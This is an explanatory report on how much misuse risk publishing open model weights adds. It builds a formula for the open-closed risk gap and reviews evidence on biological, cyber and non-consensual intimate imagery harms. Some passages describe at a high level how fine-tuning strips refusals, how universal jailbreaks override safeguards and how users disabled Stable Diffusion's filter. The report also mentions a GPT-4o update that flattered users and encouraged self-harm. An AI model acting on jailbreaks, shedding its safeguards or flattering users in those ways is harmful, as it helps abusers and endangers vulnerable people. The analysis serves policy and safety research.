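# How much risk open model weights add in different kinds of misuse

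## What changes when a model's weights can be downloaded

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or the image generator Stable Diffusion, is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through an app, website or programming interface that its developer controls. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces the dispute over publishing language models back to 2019. That year, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, because it worried about mass-produced disinformation. OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during the nine-month release, but the dispute has continued with every stronger model since.

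A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA explains in a 2024 report on open models. Anyone with the weights and a computer large enough to run them has the working model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, and whoever downloads the weights gets the result of that spending. People often call models with downloadable weights "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers publish the weights but not the training data or code. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

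People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch.

Some safeguards against misuse are in the weights themselves, because developers train most models to refuse harmful requests. Others are applied around the model, such as filters on requests and outputs, staff who look for abuse, and account bans. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained-in refusals but can run the model without the filters. The refusals aren't reliable either. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make this onerous. The worry is about the few users who have the skill and the wish to try, since many, as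 Bengio and colleagues point out, will never have either.

### The controls a developer gives up

Kapoor and colleagues name five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. Each corresponds to something a closed provider can do that the publisher of open weights can't.

The first change is that more people can get the model. A closed provider decides who gets an account, and can ask for identification or refuse users from whole countries. A developer who publishes weights can write similar conditions into a licence but can do little to enforce them. In early 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied through a form and accepted non-commercial terms, and the weights leaked almost immediately. A student in a country that a closed service doesn't cover can download an open model right away, and so can someone the service has just banned.

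Open models are also easier to customise. Closed providers decide which changes customers may make, and those that offer fine-tuning run it on their own computers. Anyone who downloads open weights can change the model without asking permission. A small software firm can adapt it to draft medical notes or to handle a minority language that large developers have neglected, and someone else can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning through a closed provider's service can weaken safeguards too, so closed models don't avoid this risk entirely.

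A downloaded model can run on the user's own hardware, so a clinic can summarise patient records without sending them to another company. This is an advantage where law or decency requires confidentiality. However, the provider cannot filter requests it never receives. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a closed service can label its output as AI-generated, whereas the user of a downloaded model can run it without the label.

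Developers also can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights later that year and which reached more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had had a comparable fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it couldn't have made anyone switch. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters casual users but doesn't remove the copies people already have. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central party that could take it down.

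Finally, the developer can't monitor use. A closed provider sees all its customers' requests, so it can notice when one account has generated thousands of near-identical messages posing as a bank, and close that account. If the same person runs an open model on a laptop, the developer sees none of this. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers could still arrange some monitoring with the companies that rent out machines or host open models, since many people use these services and the companies know which model is running. This matters more for the largest models, which few people can run at home.

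These properties reinforce each other. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at the Chinese developer Z.ai, describe how a skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the altered copy, after which ordinary users need no skill to use it. Nobody can recall the altered copy or see who uses it. The danger of a release therefore depends on what the most capable person willing to share an altered copy can do, rather than on what the typical downloader could do alone.

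A closed provider has all the powers listed above but may not use them well. People get around the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded requests, and Bengio and colleagues report that these attempts still succeed at a high rate. If a closed service stops almost no one from misusing its model, giving up its controls adds little risk.

### Added risk compared with what

This is why most of the policy debate is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what some stated alternative already allows. Kapoor and colleagues define it as the increase in risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies, such as web search. Comparing a release with closed models can give a very different answer from comparing it with existing technologies.

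The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights depends on what the release is compared with. Suppose a new model finds software flaws far better than any older tool, and a closed service would give this help to nearly everyone who asked. The service would do so because a security engineer checking a program and a criminal looking for a way in type the same request. Publishing the weights then adds a lot of risk compared with older tools, but little compared with the closed service, where the criminal could already get the help. A reader told only that the marginal risk is "high" or "low" can't tell which comparison the writer made.

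Open language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but much of it is already on the public internet. An estimate of the risk a model adds should therefore compare it with existing technology, counting only the help it gives beyond what a search engine provides, which may include explaining the information and correcting mistakes.

NTIA uses both comparisons and adds a third, with open weights already in circulation, because a rule against publishing can't affect models that people have already downloaded. The comparison therefore measures how much risk the next model adds to those. The agency also warns against using it to argue that the existence of one unsafe model makes it wise to distribute another.

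That warning matters because the baseline in the third comparison changes with each release. Developers judge each new model against those already released, so a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large total that no single assessment shows. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. A developer who can choose the baseline after seeing the results can make most releases look harmless.

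### The six-step framework

Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step analysis to make claims about marginal risk checkable. They adapt it from threat modelling in computer security. The analysis can be applied, for example, to scam emails that appear to be written for one particular recipient.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is scammers with little skill who leave the writing to a language model.
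2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Scammers sent such emails long before, so the analyst needs to know how often they worked and how much harm they did.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, warnings built into operating systems, and laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Do emails from an open model get past filters that catch the ones people write? Would a closed service have refused to write them?
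5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new, perhaps with the help of AI models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One assumption would be that writing the email was ever the expensive part of the scam.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. The exception was a 2023 study by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It measured how common such images were on the relevant forums, described the defences in place, and presented evidence that most of the generated material came from the openly available Stable Diffusion models.

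The studies were weakest on the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, on which the argument depends. Kapoor and colleagues scored the studies of scam emails, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons as offering no such evidence, and those of voice cloning and non-consensual intimate imagery as offering some. The biological study, for example, clearly described how people without training might obtain a pandemic pathogen, but it didn't compare a model's help with what the internet already provides or examine how well the safeguards of closed models hold up.

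The "six out of seven" finding supports less than its frequent use in policy arguments might suggest. Kapoor and colleagues included studies whether or not they compared open models with anything, so some of the seven were marked down for not answering a question outside their scope. The researchers note that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed. Several of them also worked at organisations that publish, host or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, though the paper prints its reasons for each score in full for readers to check. The finding is good evidence that hardly anyone had measured the added risk by early 2024, but not that the added risk was small.

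Research has been slow to fill this gap. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with closed models and existing tools. An August 2026 version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

### Two verdicts from early 2024

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves, and came to opposite conclusions.

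The researchers judged that open models add little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers had long had automated tools for this, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had used an open model for it successfully. Keeping a model closed would have done little to stop attackers, because the people who repair flaws also routinely look for them. As an example, the researchers gave the same piece of faulty code to ChatGPT and to the open model Llama 2, and both spotted the problem. Defenders can also run the same tools on their own systems, to which they have better access than any attacker.

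For digitally altered non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable. This harm also predates open models. People used Photoshop for it, and by 2020 a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older face-swapping techniques. But open image models could be adapted to depict a specific person, and once an adapted model was shared, others could use it without expertise. Closed providers could enforce limits on such images. When Stability AI published Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a filter against sexual content, users easily bypassed it. The authors saw no realistic way to stop the spread of these models, because many run on a phone or a laptop. They put more hope in action against the distribution of models adapted for this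 purpose and of the images themselves.

The risk that open weights add depends on how much misuse a closed service would have prevented. A provider can recognise and refuse a request for a sexual image of a named person, but it can't tell from a piece of code whether the person asking means to repair it or to break in.

Both judgements date from February 2024. The one on software flaws assumes, as Kapoor and colleagues state, that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models don't shift the balance sharply towards attackers. Models have become much more capable since then, so that judgement needs fresh evidence before anyone relies on it. The judgement on intimate imagery is more secure because it rests largely on models that are already public and that nobody can take back.

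### One model, released in two ways

Harms this different are easiest to compare by imagining the same two releases of one model each time, one with its weights published and one only as a closed service. The open-closed gap is the extra expected harm from publishing the weights. The comparison includes older tools and older open models, because people can turn to them when a closed service refuses. The size of the gap depends on how many would-be misusers the closed service would have stopped and how well those people could have managed without the model.

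Developers do face the choice between keeping a model's weights private and releasing them. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that its model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners would have access in the meantime. Z.ai later published the weights. The episode can't be used to measure the gap between a closed service and downloadable weights, because two weeks of access for chosen partners is a much narrower arrangement than a service open to paying customers.

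Open models also trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged about four months since January 2026. This lag does not measure how much risk publishing a given model adds.

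## What makes the added risk large or small

The size of the open-closed gap depends on four quantities: how often misusers succeed with the downloaded model, how often they would succeed with the same model through an unrestricted service, how many of them a real service stops, and how well those people do without the service. The formula below combines these quantities. It is an illustration made for this comparison, not a published result, and its worked cases use hypothetical numbers.

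Suppose N people each attempt some harm, and each success does damage L, measured in money, victims or deaths. If the developer publishes the weights, each attempt succeeds with probability p_o, so the expected harm is N × L × p_o.

If the developer offers the same model only as a closed service, the N people fall into two groups. The service stops a share b of them, the protection rate, by refusing them, banning them or putting them off. These people turn to the best other means they have, such as a search engine or an older open model, and succeed with probability q, the fallback success. Everyone else gets the help they want from the service and succeeds with probability p_c. The expected harm is then N × L × [(1 − b)p_c + bq]. Subtracting this from the harm under open release gives the gap:

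gap = N × L × [(p_o − p_c) + b(p_c − q)]

The first term, p_o − p_c, is the gain from customisation. It covers whatever a misuser can do by fine-tuning the model or running it without limits, but couldn't do with the provider's version even if the provider refused nothing. The second term, b(p_c − q), is the protection lost. It is the share of people the service would have stopped, multiplied by how much worse those people would have done.

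Neither b nor p_c − q can exceed 1, so the protection lost can't be larger than the smaller of the two. A service that stops 95% of misusers prevents very little if they do almost as well elsewhere. A service that lets nearly everyone through also prevents very little, even if misusers have no alternative.

Downloading an open model to customise it can leave someone worse off than using a hosted version if they lack the hardware to run it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for its open model Kimi K3. Someone with a laptop would do better with a hosted version. Companies that rent out hardware or host open models reduce this disadvantage for a fee.

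The most similar published formula is in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). It also multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, but it compares a closed assistant with no assistant at all. The paper treats safeguards as adding to the time an attempt takes. Suppose six weeks of work with an unrestricted assistant would give someone a certain chance of success, and getting around the safeguards takes four more weeks. With the safeguards, only people willing to spend at least ten weeks reach that chance. The protection rate b reduces this to the share of people stopped, which simplifies the arithmetic but hides how persistent those people are.

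### Three hypothetical cases

Each row of the table assumes 1,000 attempts. In the first case, the closed service detects the misuse well, and the people it stops have only poor substitutes. In the second, nearly everything the model offers is already public. In the third, the provider can't tell misuse from ordinary work.

| Case | p_o | p_c | b | q | Successes with open weights | Successes with closed service | Extra successes |
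|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective filters, poor substitutes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 900 | 260 | 640 |
| Public information | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 300 | 282 | 18 |
| Misuse the provider can't recognise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 600 | 560 | 40 |

In the first case, the service stops 900 people, but 180 of them succeed anyway, as do 80 of the 100 it misses. That makes 260 successes, compared to 900 with open weights. Of the 640 extra successes, 100 come from customisation and 540 from losing the service's protection.

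In the second case, the service is just as good at stopping people, but it prevents only 18 successes because the people it turns away succeed nearly as often without the model. In the third case, the model triples the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6, but the service still prevents only 40 successes because it gives that help to nine misusers in ten.

Harm can be large even when open weights add little to it. The third case has 560 successes under the closed service, more than twice as many as the first. Someone worried about that harm has reason to worry about the model whether its developer releases the weights or keeps them closed.

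### Extra successes and expected harm

The table counts successes, which is a poor guide to how much a release matters when some successes do far more harm than others. Suppose each success does one unit of damage in the first and third cases, and 1,000 units in the second, the public-information case. The gaps in expected harm are then 640, 18,000 and 40. The public-information case has the fewest extra successes but by far the largest gap in expected harm. Its gap would overtake the first case's even if each success did only about 36 times as much damage as a success in the first case.

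This comparison assumes that people attempt each harm equally often, which is rarely true. If there were a million attempts at the first harm for every 1,000 at the second, the gaps would be 640,000 and 18,000, and the first harm would again have the larger one. Anyone who claims that open weights matter more for one harm than for another should therefore say whether they mean the chance that an attempt succeeds, the number of extra successes or the total damage. People who disagree about how fraud and biological weapons compare may agree on every probability but be comparing different quantities.

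### The usual explanation, premise by premise

A common explanation of why the gap differs between harms is that it is large where closed models' filters work and small where the harmful information is already public. Tse and colleagues make a version of the second claim, that a release adds minimal risk if it merely copies capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The two claims concern different quantities, b and q, so they don't describe two ends of one scale. Each also leaves out a premise.

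The argument for a large gap runs as follows.

1. A closed service can recognise the misuse and stops most of the people who attempt it, so b is high.
2. The people it stops have no good alternative, so q is far below p_c.
3. The published model works about as well for them as the service would have, so p_o is at least close to p_c.
4. Publishing the weights therefore adds many successes.

People usually state only the first premise, but the second matters just as much. If q in the first hypothetical case were 0.75 instead of 0.2, the gap would fall from 640 to 145 with the same filters. q could be that high just because another developer had already published a comparable model.

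The argument for a small gap has a weaker joint.

1. The information a misuser needs is already public.
2. Someone with the public information does nearly as well as someone with the model, so q is close to p_c.
3. Stopping people from using the model therefore changes little, however good the filters are.

A model may add risk even when the information it provides is already online, because some readers can't follow a technical manual or work out why an attempt failed. It adds no risk only if it gives people nothing beyond what they can find and understand for themselves, or if it doesn't help with the bottleneck, the step that most limits whether an attempt succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues raise the second possibility for biological attacks, suggesting that access to information might not be a major barrier.

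A better model can change how much risk open weights add, even if the public information stays the same. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) separates three barriers to a biological attack by a lone individual: identifying a suitable pathogen, having the laboratory skill to make it, and planning the operation without getting caught. Public information helps mostly with the first. If a new model begins to help with the other two, p_o and p_c rise while q stays the same. In the second hypothetical case, raising both from 0.30 to 0.45 increases the gap from 18 to 153, although the same facts are still public. The argument that "it's all on the internet" is therefore reasonable for a model that only recites facts, but much weaker for one that coaches users through laboratory work and planning.

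Good filters and public information are thus separate causes, and the usual explanation leaves out a third, which is weak protection by the closed service. This keeps the gap small in the third hypothetical case, even though substitutes are poor and no information needs to be public. Protection can be weak because requests are dual-use and read the same whether their purpose is legitimate or harmful, or because the provider could recognise the misuse but hasn't made the effort.

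Better filters would affect the two small gaps very differently. If the service stopped every misuser, successes would fall from 282 to 280 in the public-information case and from 560 to 200 in the case of unrecognised misuse. In the second case, the gap would grow from 40 to 400, and the added risk of open weights would look ten times as large because the closed alternative had improved.

### Novices and skilled attackers

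The formula uses one protection rate for everyone, but real safeguards stop some people much more easily than others. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success. Safeguards would therefore stop a novice who gives up after two refusals much more often than an expert who keeps trying.

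Repeated requests can also work in the provider's favour. Suppose a project needs 100 separate harmful requests, and each has a 5% chance of getting the user caught and permanently banned. If those chances were independent, more than 99% of users would be caught before they finished. If a harm takes only one request, the provider has one chance to catch the user. Clymer and colleagues warn that their kind of safety argument is hard to make where a few requests can do significant harm. The share of people a filter stops therefore depends on the harm as well as the filter, and can differ from the share of requests it blocks.

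Averaging over different kinds of people can badly distort the gap. Suppose 500 novices succeed 60% of the time with the model and never without it, while 500 skilled attackers succeed 60% of the time with or without it. The service stops 90% of the novices and 10% of the skilled attackers, and customisation adds nothing for either group. Publishing the weights then adds 270 successes, all by novices. An analyst who used the average protection rate of 50% and the average fallback success rate of 30% would get 150. That estimate is too low because the service mostly stops novices, who can't succeed without the model.

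*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These are techniques that override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. This is weaker evidence of a small gap in risk between open and closed models than it appears, because the testers were experts, who probably had the least need of the model. The finding would matter more for novices if someone published a working jailbreak that anyone could copy and the provider failed to block it.

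Under open release, a novice's p_o depends on the best altered copy that someone else has shared. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. An estimate of p_o for ordinary users has to account for altered copies that the top two tiers might share.

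### Newcomers, and refusals that still work

So far we have assumed that N is the same under both kinds of release. But open weights may also bring in people who would never have tried through a service that logs their requests and has their payment details. For unrecognised misuse, 100 such newcomers would add 60 successes to the original gap of 40, more than doubling it.

Commey builds this effect into a mathematical model of release policies. It separates sophisticated adversaries, who look for substitutes when a developer withholds a model, from opportunistic ones, whose numbers grow as access gets easier. Its illustrative baseline assumes that controlled access cuts the harm from opportunistic misuse to 4% of the level under a release with minimal restrictions. This figure is not based on data, and it is a very strong assumption, since even the effective filters in the first hypothetical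 case leave 29% of the successes in place. Anyone who starts from it will find a large gap between the two release policies for almost any harm.

The formula also assumes that an open model stops nobody, which instead overstates the gap. Some people will give up when the model refuses, even if a short search would turn up a copy with the refusals trained out. If the open model in the first case deterred 30% of misusers, and they succeeded only as often as others who fell back on substitutes, successes under open release would drop from 900 to 690 and the gap from 640 to 430. Safeguards that an expert can remove are therefore still worth having where most misuse is casual, but they help much less against harms committed by a few determined people.

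### A gap that moves after release

Closed providers can improve their protection after launch. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, and found that an expert needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later one. The institute cautions that a compliant answer may still be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use, so the 40-fold increase doesn't translate directly into a value of b. The increase also comes from one of the most heavily defended areas. Differences in strength between systems usually reflect how much effort and money the company put into its defences, according to AISI findings reported in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Two companies offering the same closed model could therefore leave quite different gaps, so an estimate means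 little unless it specifies the service.

A service's safeguards can also fail all at once. Clymer and colleagues simulated this happening when a universal jailbreak becomes available. With their example settings, the risk took about three months to rise above the threshold they had set, because each attempt took people a long time. The provider could use that time to repair the safeguards or restrict access, which the publisher of open weights cannot do. For a harm that takes only an afternoon, though, the provider would not get three months of warning and might discover the failure only after the damage.

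Fallback success also usually rises over time, as other developers publish stronger models and attackers find other routes. Commey assumes that substitutes arrive at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that someone still has none after t years is e^(−λt). At that point, release adds that fraction of the released model's full value to what they can do. Commey uses an illustrative rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, which gives them a 61% chance of having a substitute after one year and 85% after two. For opportunistic misusers with a rate near zero, release still adds almost the full value after two years.

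Withholding a model from sophisticated adversaries therefore mostly delays them, which helps only if someone uses the time. AISI made a related point in July 2026 about the lag between closed and open models in cyber capabilities, describing it as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. But withholding the weights can also delay defenders. If they take longer than attackers to find substitutes, attackers gain a relative advantage, which the formula misses because it counts only misusers. Publishing a model that helped defenders enough would lower p_o itself, but it may not lower p_o by more than the release adds, as it would have to do to reduce risk overall.

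The gap can therefore change after it is measured on release day. It widens when closed models get better safeguards and narrows when new substitutes appear. A narrower gap is not always good news, because a rise in q means people can more easily do harm without the model.

### Rare disasters behind small averages

A risk can look harmless when nearly all of its expected (average) harm comes from an event that almost never happens. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker is about 0.15%, and that it would rise to about 1% if AI systems, without further safeguards, gave substantial help with laboratory work and with planning an attack. The central estimate is that an epidemic that took hold would kill 2.5 million people. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Even at the higher figure, there would be no such epidemic in about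 99 years out of 100.

These figures describe the effect of more capable AI, not of open weights, and they are very uncertain. The 90% range around the 14,000 estimate runs from 1,200 to 305,000. They still show why a record without incidents proves little. Suppose, for illustration, that people attempted such an attack once a decade and that publishing a model added 18 successes per 1,000 attempts, as in the public-information case. That would mean one extra success in roughly 560 years but, at 2.5 million deaths each, an average of 4,500 extra deaths a year. Counting incidents over the life of a model could not detect that increase.

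The added risk is easier to estimate for frequent harms, because analysts can compare thousands of cases from before and after a release and correct a bad estimate. For rare disasters, they have to rely on expert judgement and experiments with parts of the task. A decision-maker might also reasonably give a small chance of millions of deaths more weight than its expected death toll implies, because nobody can undo the deaths or the release, but the formula doesn't determine how much more.

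### Putting real numbers in

Testing can help estimate some of the formula's inputs. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* compares the altered models with both closed and open ones. This comparison suits the formula because p_o depends on what a misuser can turn the model into. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on one test of biological troubleshooting, and that other open models did comparably well. The comparable open models suggest a high q and so a small gap for that release. But test scores measure capability. They don't directly measure how often real attempts succeed, and they don't measure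 the protection rate.

Forecasts can cover more of the chain, but they combine the effects of its parts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% with closed weights, stronger safeguards against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders combined. Closed weights and stronger safeguards act through b. Screening makes success less likely for everyone, including people who don't use a model, and a defence that halves p_o, p_c and q also halves the gap. The forecast therefore doesn't show how much of the drop came from keeping the weights closed.

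Where nobody has measured the inputs, conclusions depend heavily on the ranges an analyst considers. Commey ran a model of four release policies at 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of them when the ranges were narrow and in 32.3% when they were wide. The quantities Commey lists as still unmeasured include how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, how many attackers would act only because a public release made it easy, and how much harm those attackers would do.

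## Sexual images of adults made without consent

Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that open models add considerable risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). One reason to expect this is that the provider of a closed model can run each picture through a classifier, a small model that sorts images into categories, before the user receives it. The classifier can often detect nudity whatever the user typed.

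A provider can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, though, because a sexual picture that someone made of a partner with permission looks just like one made of a stranger. A provider can avoid this problem by refusing to make any sexual images of real people, since few customers have a legitimate need for them. Setting a rule for less revealing pictures is harder, because a clothes shop may want pictures of people in swimwear, and so may someone who wants to humiliate a classmate.

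Many people who make these images are probably casual misusers, and even an imperfect filter can deter them. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that a substantial fraction of the people who make them are teenagers. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) cite a count of publicly reported incidents since 2023 that covers 90 schools and more than 600 students.

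### Two image generators released in 2022

In 2022 two companies released powerful image generators four months apart, one closed and one open. The two releases are about as close as this subject comes to a natural experiment, in which events, rather than a researcher, vary the factor being studied.

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April as a closed service. The company had removed explicit pictures from the training data. It blocked requests that contained explicit content or the names of celebrities, checked the finished images, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual content past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make non-consensual intimate images of particular people.

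Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, with a licence and a filter against sexual content. Anyone running the model on their own computer could switch the filter off. Within months, online communities had formed to make sexual images of real people and share ways of doing it. The images mostly depicted celebrities at first. Then researchers published a technique for teaching an image model what a specific person looks like from a few photographs, and volunteers built simple interfaces around it, so almost anyone with pictures online could become a target. The monitoring company ActiveFence reported that the number of discussion threads about making sexual images of private individuals without their consent rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023.

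Some of this harm came from customisation, the first term of the gap formula. Users couldn't have retrained DALL-E 2 on photographs of a neighbour, even if OpenAI had switched off all of its filters.

However, the two releases differed in training data as well as access to the weights. Stability AI had trained its model on LAION-5B, a huge collection of pictures from the web that included a lot of sexual material. If OpenAI had published the weights of DALL-E 2, users would first have had to teach the model much of what OpenAI had filtered out. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of releasing the weights from the effect of the training data.

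DALL-E 2's good record may also be partly due to Stable Diffusion. From August 2022, people blocked by OpenAI's filters could use Stable Diffusion for free, so they had little reason to keep trying to get around them. OpenAI could also see how people used its service, while outsiders could see only what users chose to post. A lack of public evidence of misuse is therefore weaker evidence that little occurred when a model is closed than when it is open.

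A third release helps separate the effect of open weights from the effect of training data. In November 2022 Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 2.0, again with open weights, but it had filtered adult content out of the training images. Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai, a popular site for sharing customised image models and their output, for three sexual terms. They got at least 179,345 hits for the first generation of Stable Diffusion and 128 for the second.

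That ratio of about 1,400 to one greatly overstates the effect of the filtering, because few people used the second generation for anything. In the same study's count of customised models, the first generation had roughly 80 times as many non-sexual models as the second. For every 100 non-sexual models, there were 49 sexual ones in the first generation and 20 in the second. Relative to other use, sexual use was therefore less than half as common in the second generation, which is a real but much smaller effect.

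The filtering may have driven some users away. In forum posts that the researchers found, users wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't produce sexual content, though one user also called it poor at celebrities and artists. The filtering reduced the risk that version 2.0 added, but people who wanted sexual images could keep using the first version, so the filtering couldn't reduce the harm that version was already causing.

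### Ten open video models

Kamachee and colleagues did a similar count for video in 2025. They took every general-purpose video model on Hugging Face from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. These belonged to ten families, each made up of one developer's model and the versions derived from it. They then counted how often each family appeared in sexual and in non-sexual searches, in three settings. The table gives the results for the family whose use was most disproportionately sexual overall.

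| What the searches counted | Share of sexual results | Share of non-sexual results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits in six Reddit forums, three of them sexual | 40% | 16% | 2.5 |
| Models on Civitai and on an archive of it | 62% | 41% | 1.5 |
| Videos on Civitai | 94% | 91% | 1.04 |

The 94% figure is weak evidence of a preference for sexual use, because the same family was popular in general and accounted for 91% of the non-sexual videos. That count also had figures for only four of the ten families. The Reddit result is better evidence. A second family had an even larger share of the hits in the sexual forums, at 46%, so two of the ten families accounted for about 86% of them.

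None of these searches counted NCII, which the researchers avoided looking for because of the legal and ethical hazards. They assumed instead that a model's use for sexual content in general tracks its use for NCII. This assumption is reasonable but imperfect, because many sexual videos show invented people, and someone who makes a video of a former partner may never post it anywhere searchable. The researchers also considered that some sexual output is in a cartoon style, but saw no sign that this distorted the comparison between the families.

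The study includes only one closed model, so it can't measure the gap between open and closed models. It shows that open models differ greatly in how much people use them for sexual content. Cosmos, for example, accounted for 6% of the hits in the general forums and less than 0.1% in the sexual ones. Of the ten developers, only Cosmos's mentioned safeguards built in after training. But they made Cosmos for robotics and similar physical tasks, so people may have found it unsuitable for sexual content. The other developers published so little about their safeguards that outsiders can't tell which ones worked, and the researchers got only one brief reply when they wrote to all ten.

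### Downloadable models of real people

A model that someone has customised to depict a real person is a more direct sign of intent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted these on Civitai by searching for models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", and found 34,439. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most were small add-ons to an existing image model, and people can train these add-ons with a few dozen pictures and a consumer computer.

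The researchers also labelled about 2,000 such models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, and judged that 96% depicted women. The "Celebrity" tag often covered people who were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

A model that reproduces someone's face isn't necessarily meant for sexual images. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the Civitai models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai's rules prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave creators a reason to avoid such tags. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any images. The models were downloaded 15 million times, but nobody knows what people made with them, and one download could lead to no images or to thousands.

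The timing of uploads of these models suggests that a new open model can add risk even when older ones are available. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open image model. By December, 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. Stable Diffusion had been available for two years, and if it had fully met the demand, a better model should have made little difference. However, the site was already growing, so Flux may not explain the whole jump.

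### How openness reaches people who never download a model

People can make these images without training or downloading a model. "Nudify" programs, available as websites, bots or phone apps, turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Ding and Suresh (2025) counted nearly 200 of these programs, which, along with open face-swapping models, let people without technical skill make such images within minutes.

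Kamachee and colleagues describe the supply chain behind these images. A developer publishes a model, and a hosting site distributes it. Other people adapt it for sexual content and upload their versions, which app operators use to build services. The final user sees only a box for uploading a photograph and, usually, a request for payment.

*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, identified 181 websites that offered these tools. Together they drew about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, though some people probably visited several of the sites, so the number of individuals is likely to be lower. Some services charged as little as a dollar per image. Of the 163 sites that seemed accessible from the UK, two checked that users were adults.

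For ordinary users, then, p_o depends mainly on what a few hundred operators can do. These operators have skill and a financial motive, and open weights suit them particularly well. If they built on a closed model, its provider could see one customer sending thousands of photographs of different women and asking for the clothes to be removed. The provider could then close that account, which would cut off all of the app's users at once. The developer of an open model can't do this to an operator who runs downloaded weights on rented machines.

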